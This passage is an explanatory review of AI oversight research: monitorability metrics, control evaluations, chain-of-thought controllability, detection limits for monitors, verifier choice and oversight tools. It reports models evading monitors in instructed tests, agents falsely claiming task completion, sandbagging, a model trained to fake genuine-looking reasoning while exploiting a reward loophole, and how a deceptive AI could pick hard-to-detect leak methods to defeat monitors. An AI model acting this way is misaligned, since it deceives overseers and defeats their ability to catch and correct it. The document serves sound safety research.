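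Outcome-property tests are the most relevant to an overseer-relative threshold because they can measure how often a monitor catches harmful acts. The hint test shows only whether a model mentions what influenced it, and a model that mentions hints could still fail to mention sabotage. OpenAI expects to need harmless tests more as better-behaved models provide fewer examples of misconduct, but says it is an open question how well these tests predict real failures.

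### True positives and true negatives

OpenAI's metric combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless runs that it correctly leaves alone. In tests of harmless behaviour, "harmful" just means that the run has the property in question. The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

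Suppose a monitor with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95 reads 1,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. It catches 80 harmful runs and misses 20. It clears 855 harmless runs and raises 45 false alarms. Its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flagged runs by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged every run or none would score 0.

A more familiar metric is F1, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If TP is the number of harmful runs the monitor catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of false alarms,

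F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In the example, F1 is 160/225, or 0.71. But F1 changes with the number of harmful runs, even if the monitor is just as good at recognising each kind. The table shows the same monitor with three models that misbehave at different rates:

| Harmful runs in 1,000 | F1 | Accuracy | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.86 | 87.5% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 93.5% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 94.9% | 0.76 |

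The best-behaved model has only 10 harmful runs. The monitor catches 8 of them but raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision is poor. A researcher who compared the models by F1 would wrongly conclude that this one was by far the hardest to monitor. Accuracy would make the model look too easy to monitor, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the model's runs while catching none of the harmful ones.

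The product stays the same because each rate is calculated from only one kind of run. This makes it a better basis for comparing models, but a company that has to investigate the alarms still needs the precision. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor in the example raises about 62 false alarms for every correct one.

A company also can't use the product of TPR and TNR to tell whether it has crossed an overseer-relative threshold. A monitor with the two rates swapped would also score 0.76, but it would miss 5 harmful runs instead of 20 and raise 180 false alarms instead of 45. The threshold depends on the chance of a miss, q, which is 1 − TPR. This is 20% for the original monitor and 5% for the swapped one, so a company with a limit of 1% couldn't rely on either. A monitor with a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.50 would meet the limit, though it would score only about 0.50 and leave the staff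 with 450 false alarms.

Scores from different studies may not be comparable either. For its outcome-property tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the geometric mean without squaring it. On that scale, the monitor in the example would score 0.87 and the coin toss 0.50.

### What raised the scores

In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Results varied a lot between tests, however, and monitors did very badly at one called Scruples, which tests whether they can tell from a model's reasoning that it is telling users what they want to hear.

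OpenAI also tested many different monitors on the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better when they used more computation on each case. In another comparison, with o4-mini as the agent, this extra computation raised the monitor's score faster if the monitor could see the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports the same pattern for a weak monitor watching a strong agent.

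These experiments are direct evidence for the relative view of danger. The agent's capability stayed the same, but how much of its behaviour the monitor could detect depended on the monitor's computing power and information. A company can therefore make up for some of the capability gap by giving a weak monitor more of both. The experiments don't show how large a gap this could cover.

A company can also make monitoring easier by changing the agent. OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of about 100, and compared them at different levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match or nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax", since the company gives up a little capability and uses more computing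 power. An absolute threshold would treat two such models as about equally dangerous, although a monitor would miss more of what the larger one did. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

Follow-up questions also raised the scores, particularly for agents that had reasoned little the first time. After the agent had finished, OpenAI asked it something like whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, then showed the monitor the agent's new reasoning and reply. The improvement was smaller if the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user but revealed more in their chains of thought.

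OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Monitorability rose early in training and didn't change much afterwards. OpenAI warned that two runs couldn't rule out a decline at larger scales.

### Problems with the tests

Random variation can look like an effect in an intervention test. Even if a hint has no influence, the model will pick the hinted answer slightly more often with the hint than without it on about half of the questions. The original scoring kept all such questions, so a monitor could be marked down for missing an influence that didn't exist.

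Guan and colleagues corrected this in April 2026 by splitting the data. They ran each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, then used 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the effect was real and the other 12 to score the monitor. They kept a question only if the effect was more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. If a model picks the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint, an increase to 70% passes. An increase to 30% does not, because with so few runs the rate would have to rise by about 28 percentage points.

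The correction removed an apparent decline in monitorability. In the original paper, the score on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, fell late in a training run. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the drop didn't show that it had learned to hide sandbagging. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions remained at that stage, too few to report a score.

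But filtering makes models harder to compare. A hint that sways one model may not affect another, so two models can take the same test but be scored on different questions. One model may also have so few questions left that its score means little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses OpenAI's released tests and the split-data filter to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size that shows its full chain of thought. The two were equally monitorable on the process tests and on an intervention test with an encoded hint. If the filter kept different questions for each model, some of that agreement could be accidental.

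Outcome-property tests have a different weakness because they depend on somebody's definition of misconduct. In some of OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, a program has to be so short or so fast that no honest solution should qualify, so the test counts every passing program as a cheat. But the limit is set below the length or running time of a known solution, and people often write such solutions to be readable rather than short. A model that ignores readability can sometimes meet the limit honestly. If 20 of 100 supposed cheats are honest, a perfect monitor will flag only the other 80, and its measured TPR will be 0.80.

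Making the limit stricter doesn't entirely solve this. If the task demands a 20-character program for a complicated problem, a model might reasonably conclude that the number is a typo, say so, and change it. People would disagree about whether this is cheating or common sense, so the monitor's score depends on who wrote the labels.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail even on tasks the model can't do without it. This casts doubt on researchers' hope that the reasoning on such tasks would have to reveal what the model is doing. The study covered only harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show how often monitors would miss something dangerous. It also acknowledges a flaw in its scoring, since a model that listed every possible influence on its answer would get a perfect score.

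OpenAI also acknowledges that each of its tests covers one aspect of reasoning and that the situations may be unrealistic. It adds that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make the model's behaviour in a test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Control evaluations

The less often a model misbehaves, the fewer chances a company has to test its monitors during ordinary use. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the company would need about a million runs to collect 100 examples. In a control evaluation, the company therefore tells the model to misbehave. It gives the model an ordinary task and a forbidden one in a closed test environment, and shows the monitor the record of the model's work but not the instruction to do the forbidden task. It then counts how many of the model's harmful acts the monitor caught.

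Each test estimates q for one model, one monitor and one kind of misconduct. If the monitor misses 10 of 200 harmful acts, the estimate is 5%. Showing that q is very small takes many more attempts. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful acts still has about a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row, so a company needs roughly 300 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that q is below 1%. To be equally confident that q is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

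In a control evaluation, the model is told to try to get past its monitor, so the result measures its ability to do so. The instruction in effect sets m, the probability in the risk formula that the model attempts something harmful, to 1. A model that easily gets past its monitor when instructed to may never do so on its own.

Even as a measure of ability, the estimate may be wrong. If the model refuses the forbidden task or performs it below its full ability, the test will overstate how well the monitor works. The estimate also covers only the kinds of misconduct the company thought to test. A monitor that catches every attempt to copy files may often miss false research results.

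### Control over the chain of thought

A model that could control what it writes in its chain of thought while still solving the problem would be harder to monitor. Researchers call this ability chain-of-thought controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of it, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. All 13 models scored low, between 0.1% and 15.4%. In one example, models had to reason about a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this 5% of the time. Models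 often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the score fell by a factor of more than ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't understand why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

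These tests, like control evaluations, measure what a model can do when told to. They are also less direct than control evaluations, because following an instruction to write in lowercase differs from hiding misconduct. OpenAI calls them an early warning and began reporting the results for each new model.

### The results for GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's controllability with that of earlier models on chains of thought of similar length, because short ones are easier to control. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the scores in the March study, which covered chains of thought of all lengths.

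Unlike in the earlier results, Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning directly, and quite confident that the architecture wasn't responsible. However, Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses a less legible design called recurrent depth.

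Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor could see its reasoning. OpenAI ran its monitorability tests on both models as agents, with Sol as the monitor. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, its average score was lower for Astra at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains grew longer. It also did worse on Astra at most lengths when it saw both reasoning and actions, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use. When it saw only actions, it did better on Astra than on Sol.

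Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty, so the monitor had less evidence. In several tests, the difference between the models in monitoring results largely disappeared for longer chains of equal length, but in others it remained. For example, a patient's opinion could shift Astra's answers to health questions while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

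A single score may also be weak evidence of a model's intentions. Part of Astra's advantage on actions alone was a real improvement, since its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another test, OpenAI found that Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at hiding a forbidden act, not because it was less inclined to hide it. Some differences came from errors in the tests. When OpenAI reviewed cases about whether the agent had obtained the user's approval, it found that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader, for instance over which file operations needed approval.

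In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it was considerably better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such instructed tests.

The alignment scores moved the other way. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. This suggests that Astra is less inclined to misbehave. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, and the number of flags depends on the rate of misconduct multiplied by the share that the monitor catches (m × TPR). If both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misconduct, Astra would also get about half as many flags. Commentators dispute what Astra's alignment scores show.

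The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra, and OpenAI published the findings in the system card. In AISI's own controllability test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning, using the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6 minutes, though Astra's figure may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has no reasoning to read when a model works this way. AISI did not test whether Astra could get past a monitor, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

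### How far the warning signs can be trusted

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

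OpenAI also calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the study's tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on what the model had to do to its chain of thought and on the monitorability test. A controllability score of 60.9% therefore can't be converted into a value for q, but it is a reason to run a control evaluation, much as a capability score is in the combined rule.

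AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor, though it is less clear by how much. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models AISI tested before release. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

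OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Such a limit would be an overseer-relative threshold. Average g-mean² would be a poor measure for setting it, because a monitor could miss more misconduct and still stay above the limit by raising fewer false alarms. A limit on the share of a stated kind of misconduct that a named monitor misses would avoid this problem.

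## When an overseer fails, is lack of capability the cause?

Lack of capability is only one reason an overseer can fail. The overseer may also lack evidence that would reveal the misconduct, or have the evidence but not know what to check. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University derives a limit on what any monitor can detect from a given record. In a test, nine AI monitors fell far short of that limit, apparently for reasons that had little to do with capability. But the test was small and used simulated faults, and capability could matter more when an AI deliberately hides its misconduct.

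### The most a monitor can detect

Xu's main example is an assistant that serves many customers. A customer asks which delivery address the company has on file. If a fault makes the assistant give another customer's address, the reply looks as ordinary as a correct one, so no monitor that sees only this conversation can tell the difference. To catch the error, a monitor would need to see the customer's stored address, or a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed.

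Other leaks are easier to see, such as when the assistant gives a blood group instead of an address. Xu uses the total variation distance (TV) to measure how much a record reveals, by comparing how likely each possible record is under good and bad conduct. TV is 0 if each record is as likely under good conduct as under bad, and 1 if no record could occur under both. In general, it is the largest difference any test can achieve between the share of records of bad conduct it flags and the share of records of good conduct it flags.

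Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad records they block and the share of good records they approve. A monitor that guesses scores 50%. For a monitor that sees one record,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

If the monitor blocks a share b of bad records and a share f of good ones, its balanced accuracy is (b + 1 − f)/2 = 1/2 + (b − f)/2. By definition, b − f can't exceed TV, so balanced accuracy can't exceed 1/2 + TV/2. A monitor reaches this limit if it blocks exactly those records that are more likely under bad conduct than under good conduct.

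Suppose 40% of leaks reveal a value of an obviously wrong kind and the other 60% look ordinary, so that TV is 0.4. The best monitor blocks all the obvious leaks and no good replies, so its balanced accuracy is (0.4 + 1)/2, or 70%. A monitor that scores 58% has a detection shortfall of 12 points. It might raise no false alarms but catch only two-fifths of the obvious leaks. No monitor can gain the remaining 30 points, from 70% to 100%, using these records.

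A company could still reduce its chance of missing a leak, q, by blocking more replies, but it would soon be blocking many good ones. Since b is 1 − q, the share of good replies it blocks must be at least 1 − q − TV. To miss only 1% of leaks when TV is 0.4, the monitor has to block at least 59% of good replies.

Xu also splits the detection shortfall into a part due to knowledge the monitor lacks and a part due to knowledge it has but doesn't use. In one control experiment, the leaked value was a plausible one that Xu's program had reserved for leaks. A monitor with this information could have caught every leak, but the AI monitors had no way to get it and scored 49.8%. Noticing a blood group where an address belongs takes no special knowledge, so Xu attributes any shortfall on that kind of leak to a failure to use knowledge.

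### Nine monitors and a 20-line program

Xu tested the monitors on 40 kinds of personal information, each with four interchangeable values. To make a leak invisible, a program drew two values at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. Xu then replaced a growing share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, so TV equaled that share.

The nine models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. When TV was 1, the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that kind of information scored 100%.

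Their shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 points, with no detectable link to capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). Several of the more capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict regardless of the input.

Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind. This raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% in the seven models tested both ways, closing 61% of the gap to perfect accuracy. When TV was 0, it made no real difference, as the limit requires.

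This shows that the monitors could recognise a value of the wrong kind but usually didn't check for one. Whether that counts as a lack of capability depends partly on the definition, since a more capable monitor might have made the check on its own. Xu replies that the check is trivial and that the more capable models in the test did no better. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained, and Xu accepts that capability may account for some of them.

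In another experiment, Xu varied what the monitors knew and whether they had an explicit rule for comparing values. Every leak here was invisible in a single conversation. The table shows average balanced accuracy:

| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

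Under the rule, monitors that had only one conversation were supposed to imagine the second run and compare it with the first. This was useless, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Monitors that had real evidence but no rule often failed to use the evidence. The six models that had both the stored value and the rule made no mistakes.

The rule a monitor follows can also make it miss leaks. When monitors compared only the value the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of these other leaks, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies because the wording varied from run to run.

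### How much weight the result can bear

With nine models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of capability could easily have gone unnoticed. The models were also much older than Astra, and the conversations were mostly synthetic.

The procedure didn't work equally well for other kinds of misconduct. Xu repeated the comparison test on sycophancy, where the second run reverses the user's stated opinion. With both runs and the rule, models averaged 83.9%, but scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). A company would therefore have to test each procedure with its own monitor and for each kind of misconduct.

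Xu also corrected an earlier version of the benchmark. Two advanced AI judges had rated all 40 of its hand-written cases impossible to decide from one conversation. But in 25 of the 28 cases where the two values could be ranked, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by looking at size or date alone. Fixing this overturned three findings. One was that models scored 90% when they had the stored value; the correct figure was the 68.2% in the table.

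The experiment that specified what to check then overturned a fourth claim, that the shortfall was independent of capability. Xu now argues only that most of the shortfall isn't due to capability. The correction makes the new numbers more credible. It is also an example of capable evaluators missing something that a simple statistical test could find.

### Stronger verifiers and different ones

Capability is not all that matters in an AI overseer, so the most capable model may not always be the best choice. Studies of verifiers, which are models that check another model's answers, show that a different model can sometimes help as much as a stronger one.

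Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to a second model. Their score is the chance that a wrong answer is more surprising than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, the score barely correlated with how much more accurate the second model was (0.12, p = 0.71). The best results came from pairs of similarly sized models trained by different developers.

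On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a stronger verifier helped. The correlation was 0.63 (p = 0.03), and pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a verifier on TriviaQA needs to know facts the other model doesn't, whereas on multiple-choice questions it may be enough for the two models to make different mistakes. They found no significant trend on school mathematics problems.

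These results don't show that a weaker verifier would be good enough, because the verifier was at least as accurate as the other model in every pair. Even models of similar size could differ in ability. In one of the best pairs on MMLU, both models had about 7 billion parameters, but the verifier answered 72% of questions correctly and the other model answered 56%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems, measuring the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a verifier accepted. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

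Adding more verifiers with the same blind spots therefore has limited value. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends measuring how often two successive checks fail together. If they often fail together, the company should switch to a different model family, a software tool or a new source of evidence instead of adding similar checks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found a related problem with monitors that screen users' requests. The monitors and the model they protected both treated explicit wording as a sign of harm, so the monitors added little protection.

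In other studies, the overseer's capability still matters. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) used different verifiers to train the same small model, and larger verifiers generally gave better results. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the capability of the model under review also strongly affected whether verifiers caught its mistakes. More capable models made fewer superficial errors, so their remaining errors were presumably harder to spot.

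### Supervisors of live agents

Unlike a verifier, which judges finished answers, a monitor may have to act while an agent is still working. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. An AI supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. *ReplayRCA* scored the supervisor by returning to the point of replacement and letting the agent finish five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score was the difference in success rates, minus five points for each intervention.

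Over 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points as a supervisor and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, scored 27.5, which was not a significant difference. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the five supervisors with 18.1. DeepSeek had also been the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so as supervisor it was mostly correcting the mistakes of another copy of itself that had a different task.

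GPT-6.1 Sol helped the agent more when it reviewed failed runs afterwards than when it supervised them live. When it saw a whole failed run and knew that the run had failed, its corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 points. As a live supervisor, it raised the success rate on the same runs by 30.6 points, before any deduction for intervening (p = 0.002 for the difference). It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference.

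The ranking may also reflect effort, since the two leading supervisors wrote roughly six and nine times as much per decision as GPT-6.1 Sol. Canale and Soulis used a single simulated environment and studied honest mistakes, so their results don't show that a small model could catch an agent that was trying to deceive it.

The timing of a monitor's judgement can also matter. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, monitors that judged an argument one step at a time missed 42.2% of the flawed ones, compared with 38.3% when they read the whole argument. Because an alarm at any step counted, false alarms also built up in long arguments, mostly among the weaker monitors. Judging step by step was therefore harder for monitors in general, but their capability affected how much worse they did.

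### Agents that don't report their own failures

The easiest information to get about an agent is its own report. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. Its average score was 82.9, above the human reference score of 72.4. It failed to complete 71 tasks and ended 64 of these by claiming success. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

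The agent's reasoning often contained the missing information. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported that the task was done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The agent outperformed people on average, but an overseer who relied on its final reports would have missed 90% of its failures.

A much simpler overseer did better. It tracked signs such as repeated changes of approach, the amount of text the agent produced and unusual changes on the screen, without using a language model to judge the run. It detected 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. But it caught none of the failures in tasks with documents or a media player, where failed runs tended to end quickly and without visible trouble.

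Other agents' reports are unreliable too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the reports on incomplete work were misleading. An overseer with a log of opened files could identify the unread ones without understanding their contents.

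Circumstances can also change how accurate a report is. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step remained unfinished.

### What this does to the threshold

The definition of an overseer-relative threshold doesn't depend on why the overseer fails, so it can stay as it is. But a company can't work out q from the capability gap alone, because q also depends on what the overseer sees and the procedure it follows. An Elo-based gap reflects these factors only for the oversight game that produced the ratings.

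An overseer can therefore fail even when the AI it oversees is less capable. The leaks in Xu's experiment came from a simulated service that could not plan or deceive, yet all nine models scored at least 30 points below a 20-line program when TV was 1. When TV was 0, even a far more capable monitor would have done no better than chance. In both cases, a company would have been wrong to assume it was safe because its monitor was more capable than its assistant.

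The cause of the failure also determines the remedy. If the record doesn't contain the evidence, the company needs another record. If a simple program catches what the monitor misses, better instructions for the monitor may be enough, or the company could use the program. A stronger monitor is the obvious choice only when the record contains the evidence and the monitor has been told what to check but still can't follow what the AI did.

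### A deliberate deceiver

The main reply is that these experiments leave out the most dangerous kind of AI. Xu decided how visible each leak would be, but a deceptive AI could make that choice itself. Suppose it can leak data by a conspicuous method with a TV of 0.9 or a discreet one with a TV of 0.1. If it uses each method half the time, a monitor could reach a balanced accuracy of up to 75%. If it can identify which method is harder to detect and always uses that one, the limit falls to 55%, however intelligent the monitor is.

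Capability matters here too, but mainly the AI's, because the AI needs the situational awareness and stealth that Phuong and colleagues tested. If a more capable AI can choose from more harmful actions that leave little trace, q will rise with the AI's capability even if the monitor and its records stay the same.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reach a similar conclusion about written reasoning. They divide a monitor's errors into failures to interpret the reasoning and failures to judge whether the resulting conduct is bad. They expect most errors with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning, to be failures of judgement. If a model reasoned in a hidden code, failures of interpretation could become the larger problem.

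According to Anwar and colleagues, a copy of the same model would be best able to interpret such a code. This conflicts with the advice to choose a verifier from a different model family, because a copy may understand the hidden reasoning but share the model's blind spots. It might also share the model's goals, which again raises Soares's question of why such an overseer would report honestly.

How much capability a deceiver needs depends on the overseer. Kumar and colleagues say that an agent could easily avoid several of their warning signs, for example by keeping its runs short and not writing that it was changing its approach. Anwar and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems where any negative answer earned full marks, and also rewarded it for satisfying a monitor. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while exploiting this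 loophole. Training produced this deceptive behaviour without the model needing to be cleverer than its monitor.

Some misconduct is hard to hide however capable the AI is. An AI that copies a large file out of a company has to send the data somewhere, and a network log that it can't alter may record the transfer. Rerunning the same request gives less reliable evidence because, as Xu notes, a system that recognises the test can behave well during it. A company that relies on repeated runs therefore needs to know whether its AI can tell them from ordinary use.

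## How does the threshold move as oversight tools improve?

Better oversight tools raise the threshold, which is the level of capability at which an AI can get past its overseers. To keep its AI below the threshold, a company has to improve its tools about as fast as the AI improves. The threshold can also fall without the AI becoming more capable, for example if the AI writes down less of its reasoning or produces more work than its overseers can review.

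### One-off and lasting improvements

Suppose an overseer's rating in some oversight game is 100 points higher than the AI's. The AI gains 150 points a year and the overseer gains 100, so the lead shrinks by 50 points a year and is gone in two years. If the lead is L points and the AI and the overseer gain g_A and g_O points a year, the lead lasts

L / (g_A − g_O) years.

The company could buy a tool that adds 100 points to the overseer's rating once, or find a way to raise the overseer's yearly gain to 150 points. The table shows the overseer's lead in each case:

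| Year | No improvement | One gain of 100 points | Overseer gains 150 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | −200 | −100 | 100 |

The one-off gain makes the lead last two years longer. The higher yearly gain looks worse at first and no better after two years, but it holds the lead steady for as long as both rates last. A smaller increase would not do this. Raising the overseer's yearly gain to only 125 points would make the lead last four years, the same as with the one-off tool.

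Most companies would need to act long before the lead is gone. A company that starts 900 points ahead but needs an 800-point lead to keep failures to 1% will use up its 100 spare points in two years at the original rates.

A new 100-point tool every two years would work as well as an extra 50 points a year, but the company would have to keep finding new tools. The company can more easily rely on lasting improvement if each tool helps build the next, or if a tool improves along with the AI it checks.

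EleutherAI, an AI research group, found some evidence that better tools reveal more misconduct. Anthropic has repeatedly rescored some models with newer versions of Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations likely to bring out misaligned behaviour. The unchanged models tended to score worse with newer versions. But Anthropic also changed the AI judges that grade the results, and stricter judges could have had a similar effect.

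### Formal proof checking

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Overseers who lack the skill or time to follow a proof themselves can use it to learn whether the steps are valid.

OpenAI published two batches of AI-written mathematics in 2026. On 1 August it released ten results, each with a formal Lean proof that a computer could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

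A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He was mainly worried that some of the ones without Lean proofs might contain serious errors.

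Proof checking can keep up with more capable AIs unusually well. Lean checks each step mechanically, so a more capable AI is no more likely to get a false proof accepted unless it finds a flaw in Lean itself. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, the AI's slope is close to zero. An untrusted AI can even write the formal proof, since Lean will check it anyway. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours in September to produce a disputed solution to a famous problem about fluids, and that formalisation and verification took another 17.

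People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims, as noze points out. Suppose a company wants proof that every secure program keeps its users' data private, but its formal definition of "secure" mistakenly excludes every program. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the proof doesn't show that any real program keeps data private.

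Proof checking also covers only claims that someone can state formally. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but someone has to write a specification that rules out everything the company is worried about. It's much harder to state formally that an AI's advice is honest or that an experiment is good evidence of alignment, so proof checking barely moves the threshold for work like this.

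### Reading a model's internal activity

Tools that read a model's internal activity give the overseer information that may be missing from the model's words and actions. In terms of Xu's limit, they can increase the total variation distance between records of good and bad conduct, so even a perfect monitor could catch more bad conduct.

The detectors in OpenAI's monitoring system check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. People couldn't sort through these problems by hand. If the detectors raised one false alarm per million tokens and a company's models produced ten billion tokens a day, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day.

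The detectors also limit what the later stages can find. If the detectors flag 90% of misconduct and the investigators see only flagged cases, the system can't catch more than 90%. If the investigators then recognise 90% of the misconduct they see, the system catches 81%.

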